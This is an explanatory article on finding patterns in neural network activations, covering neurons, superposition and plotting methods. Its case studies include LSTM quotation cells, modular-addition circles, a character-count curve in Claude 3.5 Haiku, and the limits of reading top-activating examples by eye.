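# Manual and automated discovery of patterns in neural network activations

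## What is an activation, and what counts as a pattern in it?

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation on that input. "Activation" can also mean the whole list of these numbers at one layer. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input, so they are a natural place to look for what a network represents about a particular sentence or image.

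The study of these internals is part of a field called interpretability, and researchers did much of the early work by eye. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 went through the units of language-processing networks one at a time. They found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line, though nothing in the training had singled those things out. Language models have since grown to hundreds of thousands of units or more, and researchers now also use algorithms and other language models to search them.

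### From tokens to activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel because the layers pass information through it and it does no processing of its own.

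Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: for the current token, an attention head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from their streams, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) then works on each token separately. If $h$ stands for the streams as they enter a layer, and one leaves out some rescaling, the layer computes

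$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), attention brings information about "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one token's stream, and an MLP block combines them into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

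A neuron, in work on transformers, is one hidden unit of an MLP block. In the classic design, neuron $j$ has a list of incoming weights $w_j$ and a constant $b_j$, and its activation is

$$a_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot h' + b_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The block multiplies $a_j$ by a second list of weights, the neuron's outgoing vector, and adds the product to the stream. Many recent models use a variant in which the activation is the product of two weighted sums, only one of which has gone through the nonlinear function. The smallest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, 4,096 numbers in its residual stream and 14,336 neurons per layer. That makes 458,752 neurons.

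The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that individual coordinates of the residual stream lack. One could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the weights on either side to match, and get a model that behaves identically but has entirely different coordinates. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that it only makes sense to ask whether a single unit is interpretable where the architecture makes single units special in this way, and that even there, a unit is not guaranteed to be interpretable.

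### The table

To record activations, a researcher attaches small functions called hooks to the network, which copy the activations as the network processes text. The hooks in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) return one array per layer, with a row for each token and a column for each unit. Stacking the arrays from many texts produces a large table. For *TopoAct* (2019), a tool for exploring the shape of activations, researchers built such tables from BERT, an early transformer with 12 layers of 768 units each. They used 4,780 sentences containing 81,857 tokens, which produced about 63 million numbers per layer. The same number of tokens in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 would produce about 37.6 billion numbers across all its layers for the neurons alone.

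Researchers have to choose which activations to put in the table. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the main choices as the layer, the component (the residual stream, one attention head, an MLP block) and the token position. Some researchers keep only the activations at the last token of each text, some use the token that mentions the concept they are studying, and others average over all tokens. *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* (2025) replaces the activation values with a one for each token's most active neurons and a zero for the rest, so a neuron's column shows the tokens for which it was among the most active.

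The choice of text matters at least as much. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) gives the example of a neuron's response to a "for" loop in code. Two programs that contain a loop also differ in their variable names, length and surrounding code, and the activation differs with them. The neuron therefore has a distribution of responses to loops, with a mean and a spread, over the population of programs the researcher picked. Neurons also differ in scale, so a difference of 0.5 is large for a neuron that varies by tenths and negligible for one that varies by tens. To make neurons comparable, Wilam subtracts each neuron's average on ordinary code and divides by its usual spread.

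### Kinds of pattern

A pattern here is a regularity in the table of activations that correlates with something in the text or the model's output. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input or upcoming output that the network represents, whether in one neuron or many.

The simplest pattern is a unit selective for one thing. Barez and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activation is large whenever the token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. If changing that activation by hand also pushes the output towards or away from blue things, they would say the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. The second condition is harder to test, because a column in a table of activations can show only the first.

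Often a pattern is visible only in a combination of columns. Suppose six tokens have the following activations on two neurons, and three of the tokens share a property, such as being part of a quotation.

| Token | Has the property | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| B | yes | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| C | yes | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| D | no | 2 | 3 | −1 |
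| E | no | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| F | no | 4 | 5 | −1 |

Neuron 1 alone cannot separate the tokens that have the property from those that don't. Its values are 1, 3 and 5 for the tokens with the property and 0, 2 and 4 for the others, so even the best cut-off gets two of the six tokens wrong. Neuron 2 has the same problem, with the two sets of values swapped. But neuron 1 minus neuron 2 is +1 for every token with the property and −1 for every token without it.

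The difference between two units' activations is an example of a direction, a weighted combination of units treated as a single axis in the space of activations. Its weights are 1 and −1, but a direction in a real model may have thousands of weights. The best-known directions come from word embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", which suggests that one direction represents gender and another royalty.

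A cluster is a set of inputs, or rows, whose activations lie close together and apart from the rest. Activations can also form a curve or some other shape. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports circular arrangements for the days of the week and for the months of the year in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Researchers have also described a helix for numbers and map-like layouts for places and dates.

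It can be hard to tell whether a circle in the activations is continuous or made of separate states. The 2024 paper argued that its circles respect a continuous notion of time. If so, a point partway from Monday to Tuesday should represent something, perhaps Monday evening. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved the activation round the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. In ordinary web text, the weekdays also formed seven clumps with empty space between them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is really seven separate states in a ring, and for weekdays their evidence looks strong. A smooth curve drawn through the seven averages would look like a continuous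 circle even if the states were separate.

A pattern can also be a group of units that fire together. In the toy table, neurons 1 and 2 tend to rise and fall together (their correlation is 0.83), but their sum can't be used to detect the property, because it takes the values 5, 1 and 9 in both groups. Joint firing can easily be irrelevant in this way, so *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by their joint influence on the prediction. It multiplies each neuron's activation by the rate at which the log-probability of the model's top prediction changes with that activation, and links neurons that score high on the same prompts more often than expected from their individual frequencies. One resulting group has six neurons across six layers of Llama-3.1-8B and promotes words that begin with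 a vowel after "an". For the text "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 0.75. When the six neurons are ablated (set to zero), the top prediction becomes "crucial", with a probability of 0.33.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons respond to several things that look unrelated, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two from the image classifier ResNet50: neuron 1929 was highly active on lipstick and on wild boars, and neuron 1506 on clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. The label depends partly on what people judge to be unrelated. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts people have no word for, so things that look unrelated could in principle be instances of one such concept.

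One hypothesis about why this happens, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions share units. In a space of $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly so. Because the angles are not exact, an active feature also looks like slight activity in others, which is called interference. There is little interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because they are then seldom active together.

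Two units can store three features exactly if only one feature is active at a time. The three features can be represented as arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, reading along the three arrows gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing the negative numbers with zero gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. When the first two features are active together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature comes out at half its true strength. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks of this form on artificial data. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually active, but stored more when they were rarely active.

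Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. In the toy table, if $s$ is the sum of the two activations and $p$ is their difference, then neuron 1 is $(s+p)/2$ and neuron 2 is $(s-p)/2$. Both neurons mix two quantities, but nothing is in superposition because there are as many neurons as quantities. The neuron axes just don't line up with the directions of $s$ and $p$. Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis that nobody has yet established, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were no more features than neurons. The hypothesis has still shaped the tools for finding patterns, above all sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn a large dictionary of directions from recorded activations.

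### Proposing, naming and testing

Discovering a pattern involves proposing it, naming it and testing it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes nearly the same sequence, which it calls decomposition, description and validation, and stresses that a description is only a hypothesis until someone validates it.

A proposed pattern can come from a concept or from the activations themselves. We can start with a concept and look for where it shows up. In the toy table, the tokens with the property average (3, 2) and the others average (2, 3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (1, −1), the direction that separates the two groups. We can also start with the activations and no labels, plot the six points, and notice that they fall on two parallel lines. A person can do this by hand for a small table, but for one with thousands of columns people usually use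 an algorithm, which may return far more candidates than anyone could look at.

Naming a unit or direction means writing a short description of what it responds to or what it does to the output. The usual method is to collect the top-activating examples, the inputs on which the activation is highest, and look for what they have in common. People did this for years, and language models now do it too. Either can test a description by using it to predict the activation on inputs that weren't used to write it. Another test is to ablate the unit, or steer the network by raising the unit's activation, and see whether the output changes as the description implies.

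"Manual" and "automated" are the ends of a range. At the manual end, a researcher reads plots and does everything else by hand. At the automated end, an interpretability agent, which is a language model with tools, proposes hypotheses about a network's internals and runs the experiments. Much work falls in between. Barez and colleagues recommend that software extract candidates, draft explanations and run routine checks, while people set the scope, audit a random sample of perhaps 5 per cent and investigate the failures. Shilov and colleagues found groups of neurons through an automatic search over ten million prompts, but people first chose the mix of web text, Wikipedia and mathematics, excluded the model's last two layers because these made the search noisier, and set the thresholds that a group had to pass.

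## How do researchers find patterns by looking at plots?

Nobody can read a table of billions of activations, so researchers plot parts of it. Some plots show a single unit, which is one column of the table. Others combine hundreds or thousands of columns to show which inputs lie near one another.

### Views of a single unit

The most common way to view a neuron is through a list of its top-activating examples. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) made such lists for OLMo-7B, an open language model, from 45,734 texts containing just over 20 million tokens. They kept 16 examples per list and let each text appear only once, so that a single odd document couldn't fill the list. Neuroscope, a website the researcher Neel Nanda launched in 2022, has such lists for a range of models.

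When a neuron responds strongly to one thing, a list like this often makes that obvious within seconds. But 16 tokens out of 20 million is less than one in a million, and the list leaves out the neuron's moderate activations, which are far more common than its peaks. If a neuron has two unrelated triggers and one produces slightly lower activations, the list may only have examples of the stronger one.

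Researchers can also colour each token or character in a passage of text by the unit's activation. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Li, 2015) uses a scale from red for −1 to blue for +1. The colours make it easy to see where a unit turns on, how long it stays on and whether it changes suddenly or gradually. For example, a reader will quickly recognise a unit that is on from an opening quotation mark to the closing one. In a list of peaks, the same unit would appear as a set of unremarkable words that happen to be inside quotations. However, a person has time to look at only a few passages and a few units, and has to choose which ones.

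A histogram divides the full range of a unit's activations into intervals and shows how many tokens fall into each. A tall bar near zero with a long, thin tail suggests a unit that responds to something rare, while two separate humps suggest a unit that works like a switch. Wide intervals can merge two humps into one, and very narrow intervals can make random variation look like humps.

A histogram does not show which tokens are in each bar, so it helps to read examples from the whole range of activations. Gerstner and Schütze describe Neuron viewer, a tool in OpenAI's 2024 Transformer Debugger that shows texts from several slices of the distribution, such as the top 0.1 per cent and the bottom 50 per cent. In a data set of 20 million tokens, the top 0.1 per cent is 20,000 tokens, and the 16 with the highest activations may not be typical even of those.

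### Gated neurons and their signs

In older designs the nonlinear function removes negative numbers or nearly does, so it makes sense to concentrate on high activations. But Llama, OLMo and many other current models use gated neurons, the variant whose activation is a product of two weighted sums, and there the highest activations can be misleading. Each sum has its own list of incoming weights, and $h'$ is again the residual stream that enters the MLP block:

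$$g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot h', \qquad u = w_{\text{in}} \cdot h', \qquad a = \mathrm{Swish}(g)\, u,$$

where $\mathrm{Swish}(g) = g/(1+e^{-g})$. For large positive $g$, Swish is close to $g$ itself. For negative $g$ it is slightly negative and never goes below about −0.28. The sign of the activation therefore depends on the signs of both sums, as in this example with sums of 2 and 3.

| Gate sum $g$ | Other sum $u$ | Swish($g$) | Activation $a$ |
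|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +3 | 1.76 | +5.28 |
| +2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −2 | +3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | +0.72 |

A positive activation can come from two positive sums or from two negative ones, which are opposite situations. The activation from two negative sums is usually much smaller, so a list of the highest activations will consist almost entirely of cases where both sums are positive. GLUScope has a separate list for each of the four sign combinations and gives their frequencies.

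Gerstner and Schütze show why this matters with neuron 9634 in the last layer of OLMo-7B. They already knew from the weights that its outgoing vector closely matches the model's output vector for the word "again", and that both lists of incoming weights point roughly the opposite way. Because the incoming lists are so similar, they expected the two sums to usually have the same sign, which would make the activation mostly positive. But the gate sum was positive and the other sum negative on 67.7 per cent of tokens, so the activation was usually negative.

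They then read the examples and found no pattern where both sums were positive. The strongest activation there was on "door", followed by "often", and the next strongest was at the end of "volcanoes", followed by "body". They also found no pattern where the gate sum was negative and the other sum was positive. Where the gate sum was positive and the other sum was negative, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Where both sums were negative, which happened on 17.34 per cent of tokens, "again" was often the correct next word or at least a plausible one, for instance after "once". The activation is positive in these cases, so the neuron makes "again" more likely.

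The activations with two negative sums never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's activations overall ranged from −5.12 to 3.48, so an ordinary list of the highest and lowest activations would have missed the neuron's clearest pattern. This is only one neuron, though, and Gerstner and Schütze had a strong hint from the weights about which word to look for. Their website covers only a few selected neurons because nobody could read a page for every neuron in the model.

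### Scatter plots

A scatter plot of activations has one dot for each token or image. Each dot represents thousands of activation values, which researchers must first reduce to two coordinates.

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses new axes according to how much the data vary along them. The first step is to subtract the average row from every row, which puts the centre of the cloud of dots at zero. If $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the resulting rows, the first axis is the direction $v$ of length 1 that makes the variance of the projected data as large as possible:

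$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (v \cdot x_i)^2.$$

The second axis is the direction with the most variance among those at right angles to the first. Each later axis is chosen the same way, at right angles to all the earlier ones. The axes are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. A plot of the first two axes keeps at least as much of the total variance as any other projection onto a plane.

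The six-token table from the previous section is small enough to do PCA by hand. The first axis is the sum of the two neurons and has a variance of 5.33, which is 91 per cent of the total. The second axis is their difference and has a variance of 0.5. The property in that table depends entirely on the difference, so a plot of the first axis alone would lose all the information about the property. PCA selects for variance, and what varies most in a language model's activations may not be what a researcher is looking for.

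An advantage of PCA is that its projection never increases the distance between points. Two dots that are far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the full space, though dots that overlap in the plot may be far apart along an axis it leaves out.

The methods t-SNE (from 2008) and UMAP (from 2018) have no straight axes. Their purpose is to keep neighbours together. For every pair of rows, t-SNE converts the distance into a weight $p_{ij}$ that is high for close neighbours and almost zero for everything else. It places the dots on a plane, computes a similar weight $q_{ij}$ from their positions there, and moves the dots in small steps to reduce

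$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

If two rows are close neighbours but their dots end up far apart on the plane, $p_{ij}$ is high and $q_{ij}$ is low, so the pair adds a lot to the sum. If the rows themselves are far apart, $p_{ij}$ is near zero and the pair adds almost nothing directly, wherever its dots are placed. UMAP links each row to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the dots by pulling linked ones together and pushing others apart.

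Both methods are good at revealing groups that PCA would plot on top of one another. But the horizontal and vertical positions have no meaning of their own, and neither the size of a group nor the gap between two groups can be interpreted reliably. The result also depends on settings such as how many neighbours count as close.

### The activation atlas

An activation atlas is a plot that shows images instead of dots. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) presents atlases of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Carter and colleagues ran a million photographs through the network and recorded a list of activations for one randomly chosen patch of each photograph. They used UMAP to arrange the million lists on a plane, laid a grid over the plane and averaged the activations inside each cell. For each average, a program then generated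 an image by adjusting pixels step by step until the image produced roughly that activation in the network. Each cell is also labeled with the class that its average activation most supports.

In the atlas of a middle layer, animal heads are at the top left. Below them come fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet, then bare ground, which shades into sand and water. Text is on the other side, with people above it. You would not see this arrangement by looking through single photographs or lists for single neurons, because each cell of the atlas shows a combination of neurons that are often active together.

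When Carter and colleagues used the atlas to compare "grey whale" with "great white shark", they noticed a cell on the shark side whose image looked like the red stitching on a baseball and whose strongest class was "baseball". The network seemed to use the same combination of neurons for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to great white shark. For each of several such comparisons, they then tried ten patches on 1,000 images of the original class. About two in five images changed to the predicted class. The patterns they found in the atlas did affect the network's answers, although they say that not every comparison reveals such a patch and that they tested only one model.

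Each picture in an atlas shows an average, so it hides differences within a cell, and changing the grid can hide or reveal a feature. Similar pictures appear in different places in the atlases of two layers, and Carter and colleagues found it hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different models. They could trace paths across the flat layout, for example from one person to a crowd, but did not know what those paths looked like in the full space. They also tried standard clustering methods but preferred UMAP with a grid, partly because they thought the images from the clusters looked worse and were harder to interpret. Choosing a method this way favours pictures that are easy to interpret, which aren't necessarily the most faithful.

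### Cells for quotation marks and line length

Karpathy and colleagues worked before the transformer existed, with networks that read a text one character at a time and predict the next. Their main type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), carries a list of memory cells from each character to the next. The value $c_t$ of a cell at step $t$ is

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t,$$

where $f_t$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old value that the cell keeps, and $i_t\, g_t$ is what the network adds. If $f_t$ stays near 1, the cell can hold a value for a long time. They trained one set of networks on *War and Peace* and another on the source code of the Linux operating system.

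Karpathy and colleagues first looked at text coloured by the value of a single cell. One cell's value started high on each line and fell slowly with every character until the next line break. Other cells were on inside quotation marks, comments in the code or the brackets after "if", and the value of one rose with the depth of the indentation. The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, even though the training method could not directly pick up dependencies longer than 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell developed on short quotations and then also worked on long ones.

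Most cells showed no obvious pattern. In a blog post from the same year, Karpathy wrote that about 5 per cent of them had learned something interesting and interpretable. He gave no criterion for what counts as interpretable, and he called many of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the network's state is spread over so many cells, so the 5 per cent is best read as one experienced person's impression.

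Karpathy and colleagues tested what the plots suggested by comparing the LSTM with a model that predicts each character from only the previous 20. If the LSTM tracked long-range structure, it should have done better than this model on characters that depend on something further back. It had a clear advantage on line breaks in *War and Peace*, which come about every 70 characters, and a large one on brackets and white space in the Linux code. Karpathy and colleagues also sorted closing braces by the distance to the matching opening brace. The LSTM was only slightly better when the opening brace was within 20 characters, but much better up to about 60, after which its lead slowly shrank.

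This is good evidence that the network as a whole used information from more than 20 characters back. It is weaker evidence about the individual cells, because a cell can track line length without strongly affecting the prediction of a line break, and Karpathy and colleagues did not ablate the cell to find out. Quotation marks and brackets are also easy to recognise in coloured text. *LSTMVis* (2016), which presents a tool for visualising the state of such networks as they read a text, notes that it was still unclear whether the networks discover phrases, grammar or topics in the same way.

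### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer trained only to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. They trained the network, which had one layer with 512 neurons, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but almost all the others wrong. It became accurate on the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed jump called grokking. By then it must have learned some general method of adding.

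With so few possible inputs, researchers can plot a neuron's activation on every one in a grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. These plots showed waves that repeated at regular intervals, and the attention weights had similar waves. Tom Lieberum, a member of the team, found this periodicity early in the project, and an earlier write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, gives it as the reason for using Fourier analysis.

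A Fourier transform expresses a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each wave. A list of 113 numbers has 56 possible frequencies, where a wave of frequency $k$ repeats $k$ times over the list. An arbitrary list would need most of them. The vectors that the network looks up for its input numbers used only six, and the later parts of the network used five of those six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

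Sines and cosines of the two input numbers suggested rotation. For frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$ and represent the number $a$ by the angle $wa$ on a circle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and since 113 steps always add up to complete turns, the circle takes care of the remainder. A network can't simply add angles when it has only their sines and cosines, but it can multiply and add those, and school trigonometry supplies the rule:

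$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

To score a possible answer $c$, the network uses a similar identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when $c$ is the correct remainder.

With a modulus of 5 and frequency 1, for example, each step is 72 degrees. The angles for 3 and 4 are 216 and 288 degrees, which add up to 504 degrees. That is one full turn plus 144 degrees, or two steps. The scores for the answers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the answer is 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

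With 113 possible answers, a single frequency can score the correct answer only slightly higher than a wrong one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.99. The network adds up the scores from its five frequencies, and only the correct answer scores 1 on all of them.

Many algorithms could produce a periodic plot, so the claim depends on how well this one matches the numbers inside the network. Nanda and colleagues found that the weights from the neurons to the output consist almost entirely of ten directions, one sine and one cosine for each of the five frequencies. When they projected the neurons' activations onto these directions, the cosine or sine of $w(a+b)$ explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance. A sum of five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores, of which there are more than 1.4 million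 across all pairs and answers. A formula with a single frequency fitted 433 of the 512 neurons well. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while removing every frequency except these five made it perform slightly better.

This may be the most complete explanation of a trained network, but the network was tiny and had only one task. Nanda and colleagues also point out that the analysis took a lot of manual work. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) has since reported periodic features, combined through the same trigonometric identities, in an image generator that does modular addition with pictures of numbers. However, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can instead solve modular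 addition by a method that doesn't rely on these identities.

### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online in October 2025) returned to line length ten years after the work on LSTM cells. It investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, determines where to break lines in text of a fixed width. Unlike a person, the model can't see when a line is nearly full. It receives only tokens, with no information about how many characters each contains, so it has to work out the length of the current line, compare it with earlier lines and determine whether the next word will fit.

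Gurnee and colleagues began with probes rather than a plot. Probes are simple predictors fitted to activations, and they led to little progress because the researchers did not yet know which quantities the model represents. The researchers then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that influence a single prediction. The features came from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The researchers noticed two features on the last word of an unfinished line. One seemed to be active when the line had 35 to 55 characters so far, and the other when it had 45 to 65.

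Gurnee and colleagues found dozens of features vaguely related to line breaks, but reading examples of when each was active didn't make clear how they differed. So they made texts in which they knew the character count at every token, by removing the line breaks from ordinary prose and adding new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then plotted each feature's average activation at each character count. Ten features had smooth, overlapping humps, which were wider at higher counts. At most counts two features were active at once, one fading as the next grew stronger. This suggested that the features approximated a continuous curve in short pieces.

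They used PCA to look for the curve directly. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the residual stream after the second layer over all tokens with that count. Six principal axes captured 95 per cent of the variance in the 150 averages, and on the first three the points formed a twisting line like a helix. Averaging first was important because differences between words and topics could easily have dominated the leading axes in the raw activations, but largely cancel out over many tokens.

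A plot of averages doesn't show how widely individual tokens scatter around the curve, but the probes helped with this. When Gurnee and colleagues trained them to predict the count from single tokens, the typical error was about 5 characters, so neighbouring counts overlap a good deal, unlike the weekdays in the previous section, which formed separate clumps.

The plot also showed that the model stores the character count along a curve, which a linear regression alone would not have revealed. The regression predicted the count from the residual stream with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, and a fit that good could suggest a single straight direction. But a straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, and giving every count its own direction would take up 150 dimensions. A curve that bends back and forth through six dimensions is a compromise, with similar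 counts close together and others further apart. The bends need not come from a special mechanism, since Gurnee and colleagues got similar ones in a simulation that just packed 100 points onto a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracted to its near neighbours and repelled by the rest.

Gurnee and colleagues used another plot to find how the model compares the length of the current line with the line width. The model has a separate curve for the width, so they plotted both curves together, before and after multiplying them by the weights of one attention head. Before the multiplication, the vectors for equal counts and widths were only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means the same direction. Afterwards the similarity was close to 1, but each count matched a slightly larger width, so the head responds most strongly when the line is almost full.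 Other heads had different offsets, and together the heads allow a finer estimate of the space left. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no alignment. The researchers could also change whether the model broke the line by replacing the activation within the six dimensions with the average for a different count.

The investigation depended on knowing which number to sort the tokens by. Once Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the model was counting characters, they could compute the correct count for any text and average by that count. They say the approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is hard to apply to concepts that nobody knows how to put on a scale.

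## What does looking by eye miss, and when does it see patterns that are not there?

People easily miss a pattern like the curve for character counts unless they have a good guess about what to look for. They miss many simpler patterns because nobody looks at the units involved.

### Too many units to read

A quick reader needs about a minute to look through the top-activating examples of one neuron. At that rate, reading the examples for all 458,752 neurons of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 would take about 7,600 hours, or nearly four years of 40-hour weeks. If every neuron had a separate list for each of the four sign combinations, as in GLUScope, it would take almost 15 years. Looking for patterns in every pair of neurons is infeasible, because there are about $10^{11}$ pairs and one person spending a minute on each would need 200,000 years without a break.

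Hiring more people helps up to a point. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) estimated that crowd workers would need to give more than 200,000 responses, at a cost of around 25,000 dollars, to test how understandable each of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) is. At the same price per unit, testing the neurons of the small Llama model would cost about 1.6 million dollars. A large company could afford that, but it would have to pay again for every new model.

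Inspecting a random sample of neurons takes less work. A sample of 500 is enough to estimate the share of readable neurons to within about 4 percentage points, but it is a poor way to find anything rare. If 46 neurons in the model, or one in 10,000, do something important, the sample has only a 5 per cent chance of including any of them.

### What the top examples leave out

Someone who reads a neuron's list can still describe the neuron wrongly, even if the list is accurate. Suppose a neuron's top 16 examples are all names of months. The neuron seems to respond to months in general, but it might respond only to months in dates of birth. A reader can't tell this from the list, because it contains only inputs that activate the neuron. To find months that don't activate it, they would have to search the text for months and look up the activations. The list also leaves out inputs that activate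 the neuron more weakly. If these are common, most of the neuron's activity may have nothing to do with months.

The list of top-activating sentences also depends on the text it is drawn from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) compared these lists for the same units of BERT across four data sets: questions from the website Quora, questions built for testing question answering, Wikipedia text, and text from books. Annotators wrote down any pattern they noticed in the sentences for 25 neurons and 33 random directions, and in 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences that served as a control.

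The annotators found a pattern for 80 per cent of the neurons, but the pattern usually changed with the data set. A neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average, so a simple description based on only one data set would have failed on the next. The annotators also disagreed about some of the patterns.

The random directions had patterns just as often, in 82 per cent of cases. A random direction has weights picked by chance, so there is no reason to expect the network to use it for any one concept. A readable list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is special. The experiment covered so few neurons and directions that it could have missed a moderate difference between them, but it does not support the idea that neurons are much more readable than random directions.

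Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common data sets, each of which covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. If similar sentences lie close together, the ones furthest along almost any direction will tend to come from the same neighbourhood and have something in common. In another data set, the furthest sentences come from a different neighbourhood and share something else. Similarly, someone who saw only Europe's northernmost capitals, which are mostly Nordic, might think that "north" means Nordic, while someone who saw only Africa's, which are all in Arabic-speaking countries, might think it means Arabic-speaking.

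In the control, annotators found a pattern in 14 per cent of the random sets of sentences, far below the 80 per cent for the neurons' lists. Most of the patterns in the neurons' lists were therefore real regularities in the sentences, though it would be a mistake to conclude that the neurons encode them. But 14 per cent is a high false-alarm rate for a large search. At that rate, a person who read a meaningless list for every neuron in the Llama model would describe patterns for about 64,000 of them.

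One way to depend less on a data set is to begin with the neuron's weights. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, compare a neuron's weight vector with the model's output vector for every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score. For a neuron that mixes several concepts, the scores often look like an ordinary bell curve. Their method, ROTATE, searches for vectors close to the original one for which a few tokens stand out sharply from the rest. It measures this by the kurtosis of the scores $z$,

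$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z) = \frac{\text{average of } (z-\mu)^4}{\sigma^4},$$

where $\mu$ is their mean and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and much higher when there are a few extreme values. After finding one such vector, the method hides its leading tokens and searches again, 50 times in all. A language model then describes each vector, and the descriptions are combined into one for the neuron.

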